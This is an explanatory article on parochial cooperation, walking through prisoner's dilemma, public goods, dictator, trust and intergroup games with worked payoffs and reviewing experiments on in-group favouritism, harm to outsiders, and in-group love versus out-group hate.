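# Parochial cooperation: when cooperation within a group harms outsiders

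## Cooperation games and the people left out of them

Parochial cooperation is cooperation that benefits only the members of a group, while outsiders gain nothing or lose. Sellers who agree to keep prices up cooperate in this way at their customers' expense, and villagers who build a dam together can harm farms downstream. In this field, a person cooperates when she gives up something of her own to benefit the other members of a group or the other players of a game, whatever the effect on anyone else.

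Economists and psychologists study cooperation largely through small games played for real money. The experimenter brings strangers together in a laboratory or on a website and explains how their choices determine their payments. Researchers usually report a cooperation rate, which is either the share of players who make the cooperative move or the share of their money that players give up. They now run the same games with language models, the systems behind chatbots. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested six models in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other games. How we should interpret these scores depends a good deal on what they have meant for people, who have played these games in experiments for decades.

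### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, a player who cooperates loses 1 unit and gives the other player 2. They get 1 unit each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate. If only Ann cooperates, she gets 0 and Ben gets 3.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
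| **Ann cooperates** | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 3 |
| **Ann defects** | Ann 3, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben, so two players who consider only their own payoffs end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

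The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general form of the game that requires only that the four payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S. T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone (3 in the table), R is the reward for cooperating together (2), P is the punishment for defecting together (1), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (0).

According to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, people cooperate about half the time despite the argument for defection, and more often when the experimenter lets them communicate.

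### The public goods game

The public goods game carries the same conflict over to larger groups and lets people cooperate by degrees. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by some factor and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Each player's payoff is then

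payoff = endowment − own contribution + *m* × (all contributions added together)

where *m* is the amount that each player gets back for every token in the pool, whoever put it there. Economists call *m* the marginal per capita return, which *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) defines as the multiplier divided by the size of the group. In the game that Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, ran with New Zealand voters, four players held 100 points each and the pool doubled, so *m* was 2 divided by 4, or 0.5.

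The game poses a dilemma only if *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1. A player who contributes a token then gets back *m*, so she loses 1 − *m*, but the *n* players together get back *nm*, so the group gains *nm* − 1. If *m* were above 1, even a selfish player would contribute everything, and if it were below 1/*n*, contributing would lose the group money.

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, held *m* at 0.5 and had people play once, in groups of either four or forty. In both cases, the giver loses half a token for each token contributed, but the group's net gain per token rises from 1 token in groups of four to 19 in groups of forty. People cooperated more in the larger groups. This suggests that many contributors consider how much a contribution benefits the other players as well as what they lose by making it.

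### Two games with unequal roles

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who has no move. Someone interested only in money would give nothing, but *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-study of more than a hundred of these experiments, found that dictators give away about 28 per cent on average.

In the trust game, the first player may send money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first player sends 50 points, the second receives 150, and the first profits only if more than 50 come back. A selfish person might therefore send money as a gamble, so Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues (2015), in *An experiment on individual ‘parochial altruism’*, treat the amount sent as a noisier sign of generosity than the amount returned.

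### Four players and two outsiders

In a public goods game where four players hold 20 tokens each and *m* is 0.5, everyone ends with 20 if nobody contributes. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player gets back half of it, or 40, so the group as a whole gains 80. Each player can still do better by holding back. If one keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, she ends with 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 and the others end with 30 each.

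Suppose the game also includes two outsiders. They make no choices, but each loses 0.75 of a token for every token the players put into the pool. If the players contribute everything, each outsider loses 60 tokens, for a total of 120. The players gain 80, so the six people together end up 40 tokens worse off than if nobody had contributed.

The four players still face the same formula and the same temptation, and each still ends up with 40 tokens. An experimenter who counts their contributions still records a cooperation rate of 100 per cent. If each outsider lost only 0.25 per token, the outsiders would lose 40 between them and the total would rise by 40, but the cooperation rate would be the same.

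| Loss to each outsider per token contributed | Players' gain | Outsiders' joint loss | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | +80 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 120 | −40 |

When *k* outsiders each lose *c* per token contributed, each token changes the combined earnings of the group and the outsiders by (*nm* − 1) − *kc*. Here the group's net gain per token is 1 and there are two outsiders, so contributing lowers the total when each outsider loses more than half a token. In that case the free rider does the least damage, even though everyone else in the game has reason to resent her. If each outsider loses 0.75 per token, a player who keeps her 20 tokens lowers the group's earnings by a net 20 but spares the outsiders a loss of 30.

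An observer can't tell from a cooperation rate alone how outsiders fared or whether the cooperation did more good than harm. That requires counting outsiders' payoffs too, and the standard games have no outsiders. Even among the players, the rate can be a poor guide to welfare. Many experiments let players pay to fine one another for giving too little. As *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* points out, fines cost both the person who imposes them and the person fined, so contributions can rise without the group ending up richer.

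The loss to the two people downstream is an *external cost*, a loss that players' choices impose on someone outside their game. A person's *in-group* is the group they belong to, which for each player is the four players. An *out-group* is a group a person does not belong to. An *outsider* is anyone who is affected by a group's choices but has no part in making them. Some outsiders belong to a rival group, as in the experiments that set two groups against each other. Others, such as the customers of a price-fixing ring, do not.

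### What players do when outsiders pay

People might notice the outsiders and contribute less. Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, tested this in a game very close to the example, with groups of four, 20 tokens a round for eight rounds, and an *m* of 0.5, but with greater harm to outsiders. A token was worth 2 cents to a player who kept it, while a token in the pool cost each of two outsiders 3 cents, or one and a half tokens. Each token contributed therefore gained the group a net 2 cents and cost the outsiders 6 cents in total.

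With no outsiders in the game, subjects contributed 47 per cent of their tokens. Delaney and Jacobson then introduced two kinds of outsider. "Local" outsiders were players from other groups in the same session, and nobody learned until the end whether they were one of them. Contributions fell to 25 per cent. "Remote" outsiders sat in a different room and filled in a survey for a fixed payment, which the players' contributions then reduced. Subjects still contributed 43 per cent when the outsiders were remote, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. At that rate, a group contributes about 35 of its 80 tokens each round and gains the value of about 35 tokens, while the two remote outsiders lose the value of about 104.

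Restraint was incomplete in every condition. Contributions never came near zero, even though zero was the best outcome for the six people together. It is less certain that people spare outsiders who are near and ignore those who are far, though something like that may be going on. The local and remote outsiders differed in more than distance. A player with local outsiders knew that she might turn out to be someone else's outsider, which could have made her more careful. The remote condition was also small, with only ten groups of four in this version of the game, so a modest restraint could easily have gone undetected. And when Delaney and Jacobson analyzed only the first of each subject's two treatments, the difference between local and remote outsiders was no longer statistically significant.

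Reciprocity probably explains some of this. In a second version of the game, one member of each group earned three times as much from the pool as the others, and the role rotated each round so that players could repay one another's generosity. Subjects gave more to a favoured member who had earlier been generous to them. In this version, the other members' contributions showed no statistically significant change when outsiders, whether local or remote, entered the game. An outsider who has no move can neither return nor withhold a favour, so a habit of repaying kindness benefits only insiders.

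Where contributions do fall, the cause could be envy of the outsiders as easily as concern for them. Engel and Rockenbach (2009), in *We Are Not Alone*, ran a public goods game with bystanders whom the players' contributions could harm, benefit or leave unaffected. Harm to the bystanders lowered contributions whenever the players risked falling behind them in earnings. So did windfall gains to the bystanders, which concern for them can't explain. The players seem to have disliked ending up poorer than people who had done nothing.

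The prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence of conscience. In *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014) had pairs of insiders play it while an outsider stood to lose from their cooperation. The harm significantly reduced conditional cooperation, the willingness to cooperate provided that the other player does. They ruled out a dislike of unequal payoffs, a wish to maximise the total and reciprocity as explanations, which left guilt aversion, a reluctance to disappoint others' expectations. The guilt was strongest where the insiders raised their own payoffs at the outsider's expense. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the effect was concentrated among guilt-averse women, who cooperated less when a passive third party might lose from it. Without the third party, men and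 women cooperated alike.

Judged only by their cooperation rates, those women in the last study would seem less cooperative, although their restraint protected the third party. Delaney and Jacobson's model has the same ambiguity. In their game, a player who cares about nobody contributes nothing, and so does a player who cares equally about all six people. Only a player who favours her own group has a reason to contribute. To tell the first two apart, an experimenter has to remove the outsiders and see who starts contributing.

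## In-group favouritism: treating insiders better than outsiders

In Delaney and Jacobson's game, only a player who cared more about her own group than about the two outsiders had a reason to contribute. Psychologists call treating insiders better than outsiders *in-group favouritism*. It need not harm anyone. A woman who gives 6 euros to a colleague and 4 euros to a stranger favours the colleague, but the stranger still gains 4 euros. In Delaney and Jacobson's game, favouring the group did cost outsiders money, because the experimenters had tied the group's gains to the outsiders' losses. A wish to hurt people isn't always directed at outsiders. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reports experiments in which people favoured compatriots when they could help, but competed more harshly against compatriots than against foreigners.

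The 2-euro gap between the gifts has two possible explanations. If the woman would give 4 euros to someone whose group she didn't know, the colleague is getting extra help. If she would give 6, the stranger is getting less than her usual amount. To tell which it is, an experiment needs a third kind of partner, one without a group label, and not every experiment has one.

### Groups made from nothing

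In the 1950s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided boys at a holiday camp into groups and had them compete, and hostility followed. Tajfel and Turner (1979) pointed out that the camp authorities had arranged this conflict and that one group could win only if the other lost. Tajfel had already tested whether people discriminate without such a conflict. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) designed a situation in which neither self-interest nor existing hostility could explain discrimination.

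Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. The experimenters asked participants aged 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to say whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately which group he was in, such as the "overestimators" or the "Klee group". The experimenters had assigned these labels at random, although they seemed to be based on the answers. No participant knew which group anyone else was in. Each participant then divided money between two anonymous people by choosing one column from a matrix of paired payments.

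This shortened matrix shows the kind of choice they faced:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In-group member gets** | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| **Out-group member gets** | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| *Total* | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| *In-group member's lead* | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

Column E pays out the most money in total (maximum joint gain) and gives the in-group member the most. Column C treats the two members equally. Column A puts the in-group member furthest ahead (maximum difference), but gives her only 7 points, compared with 19 in column E. Someone who wants insiders to do well picks E, and only someone who cares about the gap has a reason to pick A.

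A single choice is hard to interpret, since a participant might pick C out of fairness or as a compromise between A and E. Researchers therefore show the matrix a second time with the two recipients swapped. The in-group member can now get between 1 and 25 points, and column E gives her the most points, the biggest lead and the largest total. A participant who cares only about the total picks E both times. One who picks E in the swapped version and B in the original has moved three columns, and that distance measures how strongly the wish to give the in-group member a lead pulled the participant away from columns with more points. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, lists three such "pull" scores, each measuring a discriminatory strategy against a more generous one.

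Tajfel and colleagues found that participants favoured their own group when they handed out real rewards and penalties. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that the participants did this consistently, even when it reduced the joint total.

The result is striking because the groups meant so little, but the experiment had limits. Participants divided money between other people and gave up none of their own, so it measured their preferences but not their willingness to cooperate at their own expense. The group label was also nearly the only thing they knew about the two recipients, and some may have assumed that the experimenters wanted them to use it. Still, participants who accepted less for an insider in order to widen the gap with the outsider showed more than goodwill towards their own group, even if the outsider still received a few points.

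The effect also depends on how the experimenter presents the groups. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise a review by Pechar and Kranton that covers four decades of these experiments. Participants discriminated more when they believed they had chosen their group, when they shared a common fate with its members, or when the experimenter primed them with loyalty or competition. They discriminated less when the experimenter stressed equality. Most participants were white, middle-class university students from rich countries.

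### Giving, envy and punishment

Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, also created groups in the laboratory, but their participants made choices that affected their own earnings. Chen and Li then estimated how much people cared about a partner's payoff relative to their own. A simple way to write this is

value of an outcome = *w* × partner's payoff + (1 − *w*) × own payoff

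where *w* is the weight on the partner. It can differ according to who is ahead. A person who feels charitable towards a poorer partner has a positive *w* when she is ahead, and a person who envies a richer partner has a negative *w* when she is behind.

Chen and Li found that participants showed 47 per cent more charity towards an in-group partner than an out-group partner when they had the higher payoff, and 93 per cent less envy when they had the lower one.

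Suppose that a participant who is ahead puts a weight *w* of 0.40 on an out-group partner's payoff and about 0.59 on an in-group partner's. She will give up 10 tokens so that her partner gains 10 only if *w* is above 0.5, so she would do this for the insider but not the outsider. Now suppose that she is behind and that *w* is −0.10 with an out-group partner. She would refuse 1 token for herself if it also gave the partner 12, because −0.10 × 12 + 1.10 × 1 = −0.10. With an in-group partner, *w* is about −0.007, so she would accept.

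The participant's two refusals have different motives. When she is ahead, she declines to help an outsider because helping is expensive, but when she is behind, she gives up a token to stop an outsider from getting richer. The second refusal is closer to spite than to thrift, even though she takes nothing from anyone.

Participants were also 19 per cent more likely to reward an in-group partner who had treated them well, and 13 per cent less likely to punish one who had treated them badly, than they were with an out-group partner. They chose the option with the highest combined earnings more often with an in-group partner, so pairs from the same group tended to earn more.

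### How large the effect is

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) is a meta-analysis of many experiments on how willing people are to give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with in-group members, with an average effect of *d* = 0.32.

The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual decisions vary. If decisions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.32 means that, about 59 per cent of the time, a randomly picked decision about an insider is more generous than a randomly picked one about an outsider. Without favouritism, the figure would be 50 per cent. The tendency is real, but it would be hard to notice in any one person's behaviour.

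The effect was smaller in games such as the dictator game, where the partner can do nothing in return (*d* = 0.19), than in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's earnings depend on what the other does (*d* = 0.42). Favouritism was also stronger when both partners knew each other's group than when only one did, and when the partners moved at the same time rather than one after the other.

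### Pride in the group or expected returns

Tajfel and Turner explained favouritism with *social identity theory*. People base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Fiedler, Hellmann and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-national in-group favoritism in prosocial behavior*, describe favouring insiders as one way to make one's group stand out favourably. This would explain why a teenager might accept fewer points for his own group to widen its lead over another. The theory also implies that a group label is enough to produce favouritism, even if no one else knows about the label.

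The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and others proposed that people favour insiders because they expect something in return, an idea they call *bounded generalized reciprocity*. People treat their group as a circle whose members help one another. Someone who helps an insider can expect help from within the group, and she also protects her reputation there and avoids exclusion. The reciprocity is "generalized" because the help can come from any member, not just the one she helped, and "bounded" because people don't expect it from outsiders. This could also explain the minimal group results. The teenagers received whatever others awarded them, so each could favour his own group in the hope that its members were doing the same.

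The two theories make different predictions when the partner doesn't know which group the decider belongs to. Suppose Ann knows that Ben is in her group, but Ben doesn't know that she is in his. Ben then has no reason to expect special treatment from Ann or to give her any. If Ann favours insiders out of pride in the group, she should still favour him just as much, but if she is counting on mutual help among members, she has much less reason to.

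The results mostly support the theory of expected returns. Balliet and colleagues found stronger favouritism when group membership was common knowledge, and Platow, Foddy and colleagues, in *Two experimental tests of trust in in-group strangers*, reported that trust in insiders also depended on common knowledge. The theory also fits the difference between simultaneous and sequential games, since a player who moves at the same time as her partner has to guess what he will do and can use his group membership to guess, while a player who moves second can see what he did. But expected returns can't easily account for the *d* of 0.19 in games where the recipient has no move, unless people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where insiders usually can repay them.

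Newer work has made the evidence from common knowledge harder to interpret. In *Beyond Reciprocity*, Haque and Hackel (2025) had participants decide how far to trust in-group and out-group partners with similar expected payoffs. Participants trusted insiders more even though doing so was no more profitable, and the preference grew when both sides knew of the shared identity. *Beyond Reciprocity* identifies the effect of shared awareness as a key line of evidence for the strategic view. If shared awareness has this effect even when it brings no extra money, it may simply make cooperating with an insider feel more worthwhile. The evidence so far is a conference poster and a preprint, and participants may have expected more from insiders than the actual payoffs justified. Still, varying common knowledge probably changes more than expectations of return.

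### Compatriots, foreigners and people without a label

*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) compared favouritism across countries. More than 3,000 people played trust games for real money, as sender or receiver. The partner was a compatriot, someone from one of the other 16 countries, or someone of undisclosed nationality. The experimenters also varied whether a player's reputation was at stake.

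Romano and colleagues found that participants trusted compatriots more and returned more to them. In every society, participants trusted and cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation was at stake. The researchers therefore suggest that reputation may offset favouritism, although the improvement they observed was towards everyone. They found no support for theories that material security, religiosity or infectious disease explain why some societies might favour insiders more than others.

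De Dreu, in *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations*, objected to this reading of the data. Romano and colleagues had compared compatriots with foreigners and unlabelled strangers combined, and had then compared foreigners with unlabelled strangers. If people send 5 tokens to compatriots, 5 to foreigners and 4 to unlabelled strangers, the combined group averages 4.5, so compatriots receive more than that group even though nobody favours them over foreigners. De Dreu thought the results looked much like this. He suggested that people withhold trust when they know nothing about a partner, and that any information, even a nationality, lets them see the partner as a person.

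Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to De Dreu*, answered that the averages did not fit his account and that people had given more to compatriots than to foreigners. They put the advantage of foreigners over unlabelled strangers at *d* = 0.10, within the range expected from the earlier meta-analysis. The reply seems to show that favouritism existed in these data. De Dreu's point about strangers still holds, though, because using the unlabelled partner as a neutral baseline assumes that missing information has no effect of its own.

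*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using a prisoner's dilemma with 18,411 participants. Participants made 12 decisions, each with a new partner. In each decision, they had 10 units and chose how many to give to the partner, who received double the amount. Four partners were compatriots, four were foreigners and four had no stated nationality. For half of the decisions, participants knew that the experimenters would publish their choices on a website under a nickname.

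People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. The overall effect was *d* = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Favouritism varied far more between individuals within a nation than between nations. Neither the rule of law, religiosity nor exposure to disease predicted how strongly people in a nation favoured compatriots.

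How much people cooperated overall poorly predicted how much they favoured compatriots. Japanese participants gave away 34 per cent of their units on average and Bolivians 49 per cent, but their favouritism was almost the same (*d* = 0.16 in Japan and 0.15 in Bolivia).

Publishing participants' choices raised cooperation with every kind of partner but left the gap between compatriots and others unchanged. This counts against the idea that people favour insiders to earn a good reputation among them, since favouritism should then shrink when choices are private. However, the test was weak because choices were published under a nickname of two letters and two numbers, which nobody could have traced to a real person. Participants expected compatriots to give more, and those expectations were associated with favouritism, which fits the theory of expected returns. But the experimenters asked about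 expectations after each decision, so some participants may have reported a belief that justified their choice.

Most participants in the 42 nations made hypothetical choices. Romano and colleagues paid a random subset of the participants in Brazil, India and Poland, who showed the same favouritism as the unpaid. Fiedler and colleagues had 915 participants from Chile, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela and the United States play dictator games, all for real money. Out of 100 points, participants gave compatriots about 12 more than they gave foreigners. Participants from the United States mostly split the money equally with everyone, while Latin Americans did so only with compatriots.

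The favouritism in this dictator game may partly reflect a belief that compatriots look after one another. A dictator's partner can't repay her, but a participant's bonus could also come from someone else's decision about her, and both sides knew each other's nationality.

### Who looks at the label

In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) used a colour identification task to divide 1,850 people into artificial teams, then had each person compete against a member of the other team for a bonus. Each participant made 58 choices between a selfish option and a generous one that cost them a little and gave their partner much more. The researchers used participants' webcams to record where they looked.

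Participants favoured their own team in every country. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high with an insider as with an outsider, so someone who chose generously one time in five with outsiders would do so slightly more than half the time with insiders. This effect is much larger than in the national studies, but the bonus contest had already made the other team a rival, so the groups weren't quite as minimal as Tajfel's.

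In 53 per cent of decisions, participants never looked at the part of the screen that showed their partner's team. At the end, the experimenters asked participants whether they wanted to know the next partner's team, then showed it to some of them regardless of their answer. Those who had wanted to know gave about 10 per cent less to outsiders. Those who had preferred not to know showed no statistically significant favouritism. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup suggest that a minority who care about team labels may produce the average effect. An average such as *d* = 0.32 could then combine many people who barely discriminate with some who discriminate a lot.

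They also found that favouritism varied considerably between countries and was stronger where governments were less effective and where the culture was more individualistic. Romano and colleagues had found no link with government effectiveness across their 42 nations. Twenty countries are few for such comparisons. Some of the variation may also have arisen because the experimenters did not adapt the instructions to participants' native languages or the payments to local prices.

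People also treat some outsiders better than others. Psychologists at the University of Cologne published an experiment on sharing across 25 nations in November 2025. According to idw's *People like to share* (2026), a notice from a German science news service, people valued others' outcomes more and shared more the closer the two nations were in culture and in national stereotypes. Fiedler and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the Americas, where favouritism grew with the social distance participants felt towards the other nation. A single figure for "the out-group" averages over these differences.

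It also remains unclear how closely the laboratory effect is related to real-world loyalties. In *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, Yang, Schulz and colleagues designed a study across many societies to compare bias towards an arbitrary group, a first cousin and a compatriot. They ask whether people who show one bias also show the others.

### Extra help or withheld help

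Balliet and colleagues concluded that discrimination in cooperation comes from favouring insiders, not from treating outsiders worse than usual. The study of 42 nations supports this, and in the study of 17 societies, foreigners received slightly more trust than people whose nationality was not given.

*Playing nice in the sandbox* used a different baseline and found nearly the opposite. In its experiment, 344 people played a trust game with a random partner before the experimenters had mentioned any groups, and average trust was 0.559. The experimenters then divided them by their taste in painters and had them play again. Trust in insiders was 0.573, barely higher than before, while trust in outsiders fell to 0.455. About nine tenths of the gap therefore came from lower trust in outsiders. But everyone played the game without groups first. If people grow more cautious as they keep playing,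 trust would have fallen anyway, and favouritism may have kept it up for insiders.

The baseline in the national studies has the problem De Dreu identified. Suppose people give 5.5 units to compatriots, 5 to foreigners and 4.7 to unlabelled partners. Compatriots seem to get 0.8 units of extra help and foreigners seem to lose nothing. But if people give half a unit less when they know nothing about a partner, their normal level is 5.2, so compatriots get 0.3 units more than normal and foreigners get 0.2 less. An unlabelled partner might also be a compatriot, which makes the comparison even less clear.

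Most of the evidence still favours the view that favouritism is extra help for insiders rather than help withheld from outsiders. That evidence comes from a large meta-analysis and data from dozens of countries, while the evidence for withheld help comes from one comparison of play before and after the experimenters formed groups. If people stopped noticing groups, insiders would lose any extra help without outsiders gaining, whereas outsiders would gain any withheld help without insiders losing.

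The distinction between favouring insiders and harming outsiders disappears when there is a fixed amount to share. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Western nations secured a high proportion of the world's vaccines for their own populations and only afterwards distributed them to developing countries. While vaccines were scarce, each dose a government kept for its own citizens was one that people elsewhere had to wait for.

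## Helping one's group and hurting another: games that tell them apart

A minister who buys up scarce vaccine to protect her own citizens places the same order as one who wants foreigners to go without. Psychologists call the wish to benefit one's own group *in-group love*, and the wish to make another group worse off, or to widen the gap between it and one's own, *out-group hate*. When insiders can gain only at outsiders' expense, both wishes lead to the same act. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to let people help their own group without affecting the other.

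### A conflict between two groups

Researchers often modelled a conflict between two groups as a game between two players, as if everyone on a side wanted the same thing. The psychologist Gary Bornstein thought this ignored the members' own interests, and in 1992 he introduced the *intergroup prisoner's dilemma*. *Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002) reviews a class of such "team games", in which the best choice for an individual can differ from the best choice for her group, and both can differ from what is best for everyone.

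The version that Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used is easy to follow. Ann, Ben and Cara form one group, and Dan, Eva and Finn form the other. Each of the six has €40 and decides whether to keep it or contribute it. If Ann contributes, she gives up her €40. She, Ben and Cara then receive €20 each, while Dan, Eva and Finn lose €20 each. Every player's payoff is

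payoff = 40 − own contribution + 0.5 × (own group's contributions) − 0.5 × (other group's contributions)

where each contribution is either €0 or €40.

Whatever the others do, contributing costs Ann €20, because she gives up €40 and gets €20 back. Her group as a whole gains €20, because her €40 gives each of its three members €20. The other group loses €60, so the six people together end up €40 poorer.

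If the members of each group all make the same choice, the payoffs look like this:

| | Dan's group keeps | Dan's group contributes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's group keeps** | Everyone has €40 | Ann's group −€20 each, Dan's group €60 each |
| **Ann's group contributes** | Ann's group €60 each, Dan's group −€20 each | Everyone has €0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the two groups. Each group does better by contributing, whatever the other group does, but if both contribute, everyone ends up with nothing instead of the €40 they would each have if neither did. The members of each group also face a dilemma among themselves, because each earns more by keeping the money. If Ben and Cara contribute and Dan's group keeps its money, Ann gets €60 by contributing and €80 by keeping.

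Goren and Bornstein's *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (2000) illustrates the problem with Robyn Dawes's example of soldiers in a large battle. Each soldier is safer if he takes no risks, whatever his comrades do, but if none of them takes risks, the enemy will slaughter them all. The soldiers on the other side can reason the same way, and both armies would be better off if nobody fought.

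### Why the choices are hard to read

If Ann contributes, she may want to help Ben and Cara and regret the harm to the other three, or she may want to hurt the other three. If she keeps the money, her motive is as unclear as it was in Delaney and Jacobson's game. She may be selfish, or she may be a pacifist who would gladly spend €20 on Ben and Cara, but not if it takes €60 from three other people.

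Goren and Bornstein's experiment shows that a low contribution rate can be misleading. In earlier experiments with the repeated game, contributions had fallen steadily towards zero. This could have meant that the groups were making peace, but Goren and Bornstein thought it more likely that individuals were learning that contributing didn't pay. They had 120 students play 60 rounds, with two groups of three in each session. In half of the sessions, group members could talk among themselves before every round, but never with the other group.

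Students contributed 25 per cent of the time without talk and 63 per cent with talk. The second average is misleading, because the ten sessions with talk varied widely. In four, both groups eventually stopped contributing and everyone kept their money. In three, both groups moved towards full contribution, which is the worst outcome for the six people together. Contributions in the other three stayed in between. An experimenter could not tell from the choices alone whether a student kept her money out of self-interest, as was probably the case in silent groups, or to observe a truce, as was probably the case in peaceful talking sessions.

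Players may also contribute because they feel threatened by the other side. Weisel and Böhm note that players in the intergroup game sometimes contribute considerably more than players in an equivalent game with a single group, even though their contributions now hurt people. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* attributes this kind of rise to the danger people think their group faces. A player who feels threatened could contribute heavily without wishing the other group any harm, although contributing in this game does not stop the other side from contributing too.

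### A pool that hurts nobody

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, changed the game by adding one option. They called the result the *intergroup prisoner's dilemma–maximizing difference game*. Players can still keep their money or pay into the harmful pool, now called the between-group pool. They can also pay into a within-group pool, which gives insiders exactly the same amount and leaves the other group alone. Weisel and Böhm's payoffs for this game show what each choice by Ann adds or takes away:

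| Ann's choice | Ann | Ben and Cara | Dan, Eva and Finn | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +€40 | 0 | 0 | +€40 |
| Within-group pool | +€20 | +€20 each | 0 | +€60 |
| Between-group pool | +€20 | +€20 each | −€20 each | 0 |

Suppose that Ben and Cara both pay into the within-group pool and that Dan, Eva and Finn keep their money. If Ann keeps hers, she ends with €80 and the other five end with €40 each. If she pays into the within-group pool, she, Ben and Cara end with €60 each and the others still have €40 each. If she pays into the between-group pool, her group again ends with €60 each, but the others drop to €20 each.

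Ann pays €20 for either pool, and Ben and Cara get the same benefit. The only difference is that the between-group pool also takes €20 from each of the other three, which doubles her group's lead from €20 a head to €40. Only someone who wants that larger lead, or wants the other group to lose money for its own sake, has a reason to prefer it. Keeping the money is also easier to interpret than before, because a pacifist can now help Ben and Cara without hurting anyone, and doing so makes the six people richer overall. A player who still keeps her €40 is therefore most likely being selfish.

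Halevy and colleagues found that players contributed almost entirely to the harmless pool. Weisel and Böhm report that players in that study put about 30 per cent of their money into the harmful pool when it was the only one, and about 6 per cent when they had both. Total contributions also rose. This suggests that some people who keep their money in the original game do so because they don't want to hurt the other group. But part of the rise may come from having a second pool. *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* (Cacault, Goette and colleagues, 2015) mentions earlier work in which players with two identical pools at first gave much more than players with one.

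Halevy and colleagues also let some groups talk before they played. This raised contributions to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. In Goren and Bornstein's game, where players could help their group only by hurting the other group, talking more than doubled contributions. Conversation seems to make people more willing to help their group, and they will do so without harming outsiders if the rules allow.

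In-group love can't fully explain these results. A player who cared only about Ben and Cara would have no reason to prefer either pool, since both pay them the same, so such players should divide their money between the pools more or less at random. Mifune (2022), in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, describes Robert Böhm's interpretation of the game, in which giving more to the harmful pool shows ill will towards the other group, giving the same to both shows indifference, and giving more to the harmless pool shows some goodwill. On this interpretation, the players had at least enough regard for the other group to avoid hurting it when they gained nothing by it.

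### Attempts to bring out the hostility

Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein (2012) tested whether a history of fighting would change players' preference for the harmless pool. Groups played repeatedly, and some first went through several rounds with only the harmful pool available. According to Weisel and Böhm, players still preferred the harmless pool once it was opened, and in the 2008 and 2012 experiments together the harmful pool drew only 4 to 6 per cent. The groups had been in conflict only because the rules left members no other way to help their own group.

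Players may overlook how the harmful pool helps their group. In the usual instructions, the experimenter adds money to one group and removes money from the other, and the two seem unrelated. Mifune rewrote the instructions for some of his participants so that the money moved directly from the other group to their own. Suppose a player in a group of five invests 100 yen in the harmful pool. Under the usual wording, the experimenter doubles the money and gives each insider 40 yen, then deducts 20 yen from each outsider. Under the new wording, each insider receives 20 yen from the investment and another 20 yen from the outsiders. The payoffs are identical, but the new wording makes the harm look like taking the outsiders' money.

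The change made little difference. In the first of two experiments, 73 Japanese students had 600 yen each. On average, they kept 397 yen, put 148 into the harmless pool and put 55, about 9 per cent of the total, into the harmful one. Those who read about money moving between the groups put an average of 64 yen into the harmful pool, against 46 for the others, a difference chance could easily explain. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect, so Mifune ran a larger one and again found no increase. Mifune also reviewed earlier studies in which researchers made several other changes to encourage use of the harmful pool, and people generally preferred the harmless one in those studies too.

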